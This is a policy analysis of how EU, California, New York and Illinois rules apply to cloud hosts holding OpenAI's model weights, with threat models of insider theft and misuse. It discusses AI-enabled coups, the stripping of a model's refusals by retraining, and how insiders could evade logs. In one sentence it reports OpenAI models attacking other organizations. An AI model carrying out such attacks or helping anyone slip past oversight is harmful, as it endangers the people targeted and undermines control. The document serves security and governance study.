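The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company may show in other ways that it complies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CIO Dive reported that OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026.

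The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is far more specific than the American laws. Signatories must decide which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. This table lists the measures that matter most for hosts, and its last column is an inference.

| What a signatory must do for unreleased weights | How this would apply to a host |
|---|---|
| Keep an internal register of every device and location that stores them | The register has to include rented machines |
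| Control access on those devices and raise an alarm if someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device | OpenAI might not see a copy made beneath its own software |
| Encrypt them in storage and in transit, and use confidential computing where appropriate | This limits the host's administrators if OpenAI keeps the keys |
| Admit only necessary staff to data centers, and inspect for unauthorized people and devices | The host's buildings are covered, but its technicians count as necessary staff |
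| Run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access | This depends on whether the host's staff are "contractors" |

The rule on physical access applies to data centers regardless of who owns them, so it covers cloud companies even though none of these measures names them. OpenAI's sentence about inspecting hosting sites closely follows this rule, so OpenAI may have been restating the Code rather than describing a program it designed for its hosts.

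The background checks are less certain to cover a host's staff. An Azure administrator might reasonably get access to weights on Azure, which fits the rule's test. But the chapter describes the threat as insiders who seek work-related access with the signatory, which fits a freelancer applying to OpenAI better than an engineer Microsoft hired years ago. OpenAI could plausibly argue that Microsoft is responsible for checking its own staff. Signatories may also replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so OpenAI could rely on encryption to keep out people it can't vet.

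The security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model on the market, as the evaluation group METR (2025) noted in a template based on the Code. The o3 copy at Los Alamos almost certainly falls under this exception by now. For other closed models, the general duty to protect the weights continues after release, until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights.

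### Whether an Illinois auditor could examine a host

Illinois is the only state whose AI law requires outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's framework and transparency rules, including the clause on unreleased weights. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

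The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. OpenAI would probably have to show the auditor the security terms of its contract with Oracle, its records of site inspections and any audit reports Oracle has given it. OpenAI may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

The law would not require Oracle to do anything. It gives the auditor no right to enter a host's building, read its staff logs or interview its engineers. Large customers sometimes negotiate a right to audit their suppliers, and if OpenAI has such a right, it could let the auditor use it. Otherwise the auditor can examine how OpenAI manages a host, but needs the host's consent to examine the host itself.

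The auditor must also assess OpenAI's internal controls, including the senior people responsible for implementation by OpenAI, "its employees, and its contractors". A company that OpenAI pays to run computers could be a contractor in the ordinary sense. But this requirement is mainly about who is in charge at OpenAI, so an auditor might meet it by interviewing OpenAI's managers. If OpenAI's framework doesn't mention hosts' staff, it contains no promise about them for the auditor to test.

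Other governments are considering similar audits. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

### What regulators learn and what the public sees

OpenAI could do everything these rules require, and report everything they require to regulators, without the public learning anything about its hosts.

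| | What OpenAI must do | What it must tell regulators | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Follow its own framework | Critical incidents; summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Its framework and a report on each new model |
| New York, from 2027 | The same | The same, plus a statement of its owners and contacts | The same |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The same from 2028, plus a yearly audit | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report from 2028 | A report on each new model; from 2028 also its framework and the redacted audit report |
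| EU Code | Carry out the security measures or equivalents | Its full framework, a detailed report on each model, and serious incidents | Summaries, if they are needed to assess or reduce risks |

The Commission's AI Office probably learns the most about OpenAI's hosts. A signatory's report on each model must describe the security measures protecting the model, and the Commission can request further documents, which might include the register of where the weights are. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential.

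In the three states, OpenAI may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. In Illinois, state officials are also entitled only to a redacted report, so they might not see what the auditor wrote about a host.

The public can't use records requests to get the incident reports that companies file in California, and CalMatters (2025) reported that officials may also redact the copies they send to legislators. California must instead produce a yearly report with anonymous totals, starting on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Those totals may include a theft at a host, but they won't identify the host.

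New York and Illinois each require a privately held developer to provide a list of everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. The list would name a host only if the host is also an owner at that level. Microsoft would be on OpenAI's list because it owns roughly 27 percent of the company, even if it had never stored the weights. Oracle has run the machines that trained Astra, but it would not be listed unless it owned at least 5 percent of OpenAI.

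### A host's engineer copies the weights

Suppose an engineer at a host copies the weights of an unreleased OpenAI frontier model onto a private drive. OpenAI finds out the next day, before anyone has used the copy.

In California, OpenAI would not have to report the theft itself, because unauthorized access to weights, or their removal, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone later used the stolen model in a way that injured people, OpenAI would have 15 days from discovering this to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, OpenAI would have 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not require a warning about the theft before anyone was hurt.

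New York and Illinois use the same definition but allow 72 hours. In New York, OpenAI would report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, it would report to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

New York's original law would have covered the theft itself. It listed theft of weights and unauthorized access to them as safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Alston & Bird said that such events counted if they increased the risk of critical harm, and that companies had 72 hours to report them. The governor signed that version in December 2025, then signed an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, made before the law had applied to anyone, adopted the requirement of death or injury.

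Probably only the European Code would require a report about the copying alone. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* treats the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning of the breach, and further reports until the matter is resolved. The Code covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. Its coverage is less clear for a model that OpenAI never intends to sell in Europe, because the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market.

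| Rules | Report if nobody has been hurt? | Deadline once someone is hurt | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | No | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | No | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU Code | Probably, within 5 days | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | AI Office |

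The answers in the table would be the same if OpenAI had already released the model. All three state definitions cover the weights of a frontier model whether or not it has been released, and the European deadline also applies in both cases. A release might, however, change whether OpenAI's framework had to describe any protection for those weights.

The deadlines also depend on what OpenAI knows. If an Amazon engineer copied weights from Bedrock, where OpenAI can't read the logs, and Amazon found out but didn't tell OpenAI, OpenAI's time to report would not start. None of these laws requires Amazon to tell OpenAI, though its contract with OpenAI may.

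One of the engineer's colleagues could report the theft directly, because all three states must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. But New York's law has no whistleblower rules. The rules in California and Illinois prohibit only AI developers from retaliating, and they protect employees whose job is to manage the risk of such incidents. An Oracle technician who reported a colleague would have to rely on other laws for protection.

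California's law might not fully apply to the copy at Los Alamos. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, and such a contract could forbid OpenAI from telling a state office about an incident on a classified machine.

### Whether hosts have duties of their own

None of these laws places duties on a company for hosting another developer's weights. Google trains frontier models, and Microsoft and Amazon may too, but a developer has to report incidents only for "its frontier models". Microsoft could argue that GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's model even when it runs on Microsoft's machines under Microsoft's license. Oracle trains no frontier models, so these laws probably don't apply to it. The European Code is similarly narrow. Its drafters assumed that the safety and security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies,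 according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

New York and Illinois set a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without filing the required statement. Microsoft operates OpenAI's models in the everyday sense, but the penalty probably can't apply to a company that merely runs someone else's model, because only large frontier developers have to file a statement.

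New York could close part of the gap without a new law. The New York State Senate let the new office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", such as requiring developers to name their hosts or report every theft of weights. Such a rule would still apply to OpenAI, not to Microsoft or Oracle. The office has opened registration for developers, and the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

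Laws that are not about AI do require hosts to report some security incidents. European cybersecurity law requires large cloud and data-center companies to report significant incidents, and US securities rules require listed companies to disclose cyberattacks that matter to investors. Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company and Oracle are all listed. If an engineer stole OpenAI's weights from Oracle's machines, the public might first learn of the theft from Oracle's disclosure to shareholders, provided Oracle judged it important enough to them.

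## Whether access by hosts adds to the risk of misuse by insiders

Every organization that has OpenAI's weights employs people who might steal or misuse them, so hosts add to the risk. How much they add depends on who those people are. An administrator or technician acting alone would have trouble doing much with a leading model. The leaders of a cloud company or a government agency could do far more, but they also have more to lose. There is no public evidence that any of them wants to misuse the weights.

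### The argument from concentrated power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, considers how a few people might use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. People who attempt coups have usually needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. AI that did their work would remove that obstacle. Leaders might replace staff with AI systems that obey only them, or build systems with secret loyalties. They might also keep for themselves AI with superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy. This last possibility is the most relevant to hosts because it requires only a powerful model that others lack.

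Davidson and colleagues were mainly concerned with political and military leaders and the people who run AI projects. Their argument extends to OpenAI's hosts only if five things are true:

1. Some people at these organizations can obtain the weights or run the model.
2. They have enough computing power to use it at scale.
3. OpenAI's logs and the model's refusals would not stop them.
4. A few of them could do it without anyone else noticing.
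5. The result could be serious.

All five conditions have to be true of the same person or group. The third is the easiest to establish for anyone with a readable copy. RAND wrote in 2024 that an attacker with a model's weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The other four vary widely from person to person.

### Four people who might try

The table applies the first four conditions to four people. Its entries are inferences from each person's role.

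| Person | Can obtain or run the model | Has the computing power | Escapes OpenAI's logs and refusals | Could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure administrator | Perhaps, with high privileges | Only for a few copies | Yes, with a readable copy | Perhaps while copying; not while using thousands of chips |
| Technician at an Oracle site | Only by tampering with a server | No | Yes, with a readable copy | Unlikely |
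| Microsoft executive | Yes, through staff | Yes | Logs, yes; refusals, if engineers retrain the model | By OpenAI, yes; by Microsoft's staff, no |
| Official using a classified copy | Can run it but probably not copy it | As much as the machine allows | Logs, yes; refusals, only if someone changes the model | By OpenAI, yes; by the machine's administrators, perhaps not |

An Azure administrator who copied the weights could rent a server to run them, because a trillion-parameter model fits on one machine with eight B200 chips. One such machine could help a criminal write malicious software, but it could not do the work of thousands of people. Someone with 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies at once, but an administrator who took that many chips away from paying customers would soon attract attention.

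The administrator is more dangerous if they pass the weights to a foreign government or a rival company that has its own chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes people who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs. It also cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. The engineer took hardware designs and software, not weights, but Google's controls did not prevent the theft, and Google is one of the companies that now host OpenAI's models.

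Of the four, a technician at an Oracle site is the weakest case for added risk, because few technicians have the equipment and skill to read a running machine's memory. But a foreign intelligence service could supply both, and might need the technician only to open a rack and install a device.

According to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by the Lokmat Times, only a few teams at Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models. An executive in charge of one of those teams would face the fewest technical obstacles to misusing a model, because they would not have to steal the weights. OpenAI sees none of the traffic on Microsoft's own service, so it would have no direct way to notice. The main difficulty would be hiding the project from Microsoft's own employees, since engineers would have to retrain the model and someone would have to assign the chips. As AI systems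 take over more of that work, fewer people will need to know about the project.

The copy at Los Alamos would be a poor tool for an official trying to seize power, because it is an old model on a supercomputer that many scientists share and the laboratory's administrators monitor. The concern would be greater with a current model, particularly if the official also had authority over police or soldiers.

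### What a copy would add

Even someone who met the first four conditions might gain little. Anyone can pay to use GPT-6 Astra, so a stolen copy would let the thief do little that other people can't, apart from what the model's refusals and filters block. A company or agency that the thief attacked could use the same model to defend itself.

The argument is stronger for a model that OpenAI has not released, such as Astra in August 2026, or that it sells only to vetted customers, such as GPT-6 Cyber. Few organizations are likely to have such models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than one that customers use, and may be harder. One reason is that a company needs fewer copies of a model that only its own staff use. So the most widely copied weights are usually the least useful for gaining power. The hosts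 that matter most are Microsoft, which may have a right to unreleased weights, and those where OpenAI trains its models, such as Oracle.

### Stealing a copy and misusing the model in place

An insider can misuse a model without taking the weights, by running it where it is already hosted. No large file is transferred out, so an alarm for such transfers won't go off. However, the owner can end this kind of misuse by closing an account, which isn't possible with a stolen copy.

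In April 2026, an Anthropic model was misused, though nobody reported that its weights had been obtained. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum were using Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. They had gained access on the day Anthropic announced a limited test and had used the model regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they reportedly used the login of a forum member who worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond that contractor's systems, and the group apparently did not use Mythos for hacking. Still, the group got in through an outside organization with far less access than a cloud host has.

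It also matters whether a rogue employee or the organization's leaders are responsible.

| | A rogue employee | The organization's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a copy | Might sell it; limited privileges and alarms are the main obstacles | Might order staff to copy a tenant's weights; the main obstacles are criminal law and staff who refuse or report it |
| Misusing the model in place | Might run forbidden tasks; login records may reveal it | Might use a licensed model in ways the contract forbids; the main obstacle is the chance that OpenAI finds out |

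Approval rules, background checks and logs protect against rogue employees much better than against leaders, who can approve their own project, choose who works on it and decide who reads the logs.

Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 in India in 2022 is the closest known case of a license holder bypassing a check on its use of OpenAI's models. The joint safety board already existed then, since Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test.

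A contract restrains a partner only if OpenAI is willing to enforce it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Keach Hagey's reporting, says Altman did not tell OpenAI's own directors that Microsoft had run the test without approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that the joint board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it knew. OpenAI may have been reluctant to object because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

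There is no publicly known case of a host's staff stealing or misusing OpenAI's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of theft of any developer's weights as of December 2025. This is some reassurance, but a careful thief might leave no trace, and a host that discovered a theft might not have to disclose it.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

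The fullest public debate about hosts' staff concerned Anthropic rather than OpenAI. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that its more capable models would have a level of security called ASL-3, which was supposed to protect the weights against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". In May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 was meant to stop. These are insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

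In November 2025, Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. Claude runs in many data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic, so the exclusion would not cover such a team.

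Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else, but could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that the exclusion already covered the attack Habryka described. He counted anyone with authorized access as an insider, including employees of partner companies, and argued that weights are hard to secure against all of them for similar reasons.

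Habryka objected that this reading would count 2,000 to 3,000 people as insiders, when most readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and thought Anthropic's own staff would outnumber those who did. But limiting insiders to people with authorized access created a new problem, because a data-center manager may be able to walk up to a server without having permission to open the weights. Such a manager would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic's promise would still apply if the manager stole the weights.

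Habryka's reading fits the text better. The policy named "internal employees" among the attackers it covered, and none of the passages either side quoted extends "insider" to another company's staff. Karnofsky was not persuaded but agreed to push for clearer wording. The point still matters because Anthropic's replacement policy also promises at least ASL-3 protection at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It would be harder to accuse OpenAI of breaking its word, because its published rules don't clearly cover hosts' staff.

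### Whether law and reputation restrain hosts

The two sides also disagreed about whether any cloud company would try to steal model weights. Karnofsky doubted that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI is far more capable. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, argued on X that getting caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the theft could help it, and that the theft would almost certainly be a felony for which executives would go to prison.

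Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would think one worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. That year has passed without any public sign of an attempt. But Habryka also described how the incentives could change. If 30 percent of Microsoft's market value depended on having the best model, and stealing a rival's weights made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, the theft would be worth about 3 percent of the company's value. With a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the theft would be profitable on average unless getting caught cost Microsoft more than 30 percent of its value.

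This calculation leaves out the executives, who would risk prison for a gain that would go mostly to shareholders. Habryka answered with the example of Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests even though the company had much less to gain. The example shows that large companies sometimes commit crimes that could ruin them. It is less useful for estimating how often they do, since thousands of other companies had similar temptations and did not give in.

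The incentives to steal are weaker still for most of OpenAI's hosts. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models, so it would risk a great deal to steal something it can already use. Google has less right to OpenAI's weights and competes with it directly, but has strong models of its own. The legal and reputational risks are therefore a persuasive reason to doubt that a host's leaders would order a secret theft. They are a weaker reason to doubt that a licensed company would stretch the terms of its contract, since the company may gain less by doing so but nobody there would expect to go to prison.

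A host's concern for its reputation and share price does little to stop a rogue employee from selling the weights, because the employee may not share that concern. A foreign government that buys them has even less reason to care what OpenAI's customers think of it.

### Whether hosts guard the weights better than OpenAI

Large cloud companies have protected other people's secrets for many years, and Microsoft and Amazon run clouds for top secret government work. OpenAI's own record is mixed. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which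 carried a New York Times investigation, reported that executives ignored email warnings two employees had sent months before OpenAI's models attacked other organizations.

The most serious insider case made public at any of these organizations this year also happened at OpenAI. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, Alfozan had also used an internal AI tool to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The case is undecided, and none of the reported allegations involves weights. OpenAI said it keeps the weights out of its main code repository and restricts access to its most sensitive work. It has also reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

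A host could be safer than OpenAI and still add to the total risk, because OpenAI's employees keep their own access when the weights go to a host. If OpenAI's staff had a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights in a given year and a host's staff had an independent 1 percent chance, the combined chance would be just under 3 percent. With five such hosts, it would be nearly 7 percent. These figures are invented, but the effect would be similar for any small probabilities.

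Leaving the cloud wouldn't by itself remove the added risk from insiders, because OpenAI would still need data centers and would have to hire technicians and administrators to run them. If it managed them worse than Microsoft does, its weights might be less safe. Hosts clearly add risk when they keep extra copies that OpenAI doesn't need for its own work, as on Foundry or Bedrock, but they may reduce it when they replace machines that OpenAI would otherwise run itself.

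### Cleared staff and lawful orders

Strict clearance checks and Venado's isolation make it unlikely that an administrator at Los Alamos would sell a copy of the model to a foreign power. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that AI companies would also benefit from clearances, or something like them.

A clearance investigation helps much less if a superior orders the misuse. Someone with a spotless record might still follow an order to use a model against a political opponent, and a strong habit of obeying orders could make that more likely. Davidson and colleagues worried about this kind of case, in which the person misusing AI already holds office. A model's refusals are one of the few obstacles to misuse that don't depend on an employee's courage, and the Pentagon has reportedly requested a model that rarely refuses.

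### Whether several holders can check OpenAI

If OpenAI were the only organization with its best models, its leaders would be the people best placed to misuse them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their most capable systems with several other organizations, so that no small group has abilities that nobody else can match. Microsoft's license provides some of this sharing.

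Hosts can also watch what OpenAI does with their machines. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses earlier work that describes cloud providers as possible "securers, record keepers, verifiers, and enforcers" of rules on AI. Oracle, for instance, could tell if OpenAI suddenly devoted tens of thousands of chips to a new job, though not necessarily what the job was for, and could refuse to keep running it. But Oracle and Microsoft both have strong financial reasons not to interfere, because OpenAI is one of Oracle's largest customers and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI.

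One commenter on Habryka's post suggested that poor security has a benefit, because rivals could steal a model and check whether it threatened them. The commenter called this a "terrible solution to auditing", and it is, because the thief would also get the model's dangerous abilities.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's power without having its weights. An organization that uses the same model through an API has the same capabilities for defending itself, and OpenAI's automated checks still apply to its use. But OpenAI can cut off that access, which is the best reason for at least one independent organization to have a copy. Each additional copy adds less protection against OpenAI and gives another organization's employees and leaders the chance to misuse the model.
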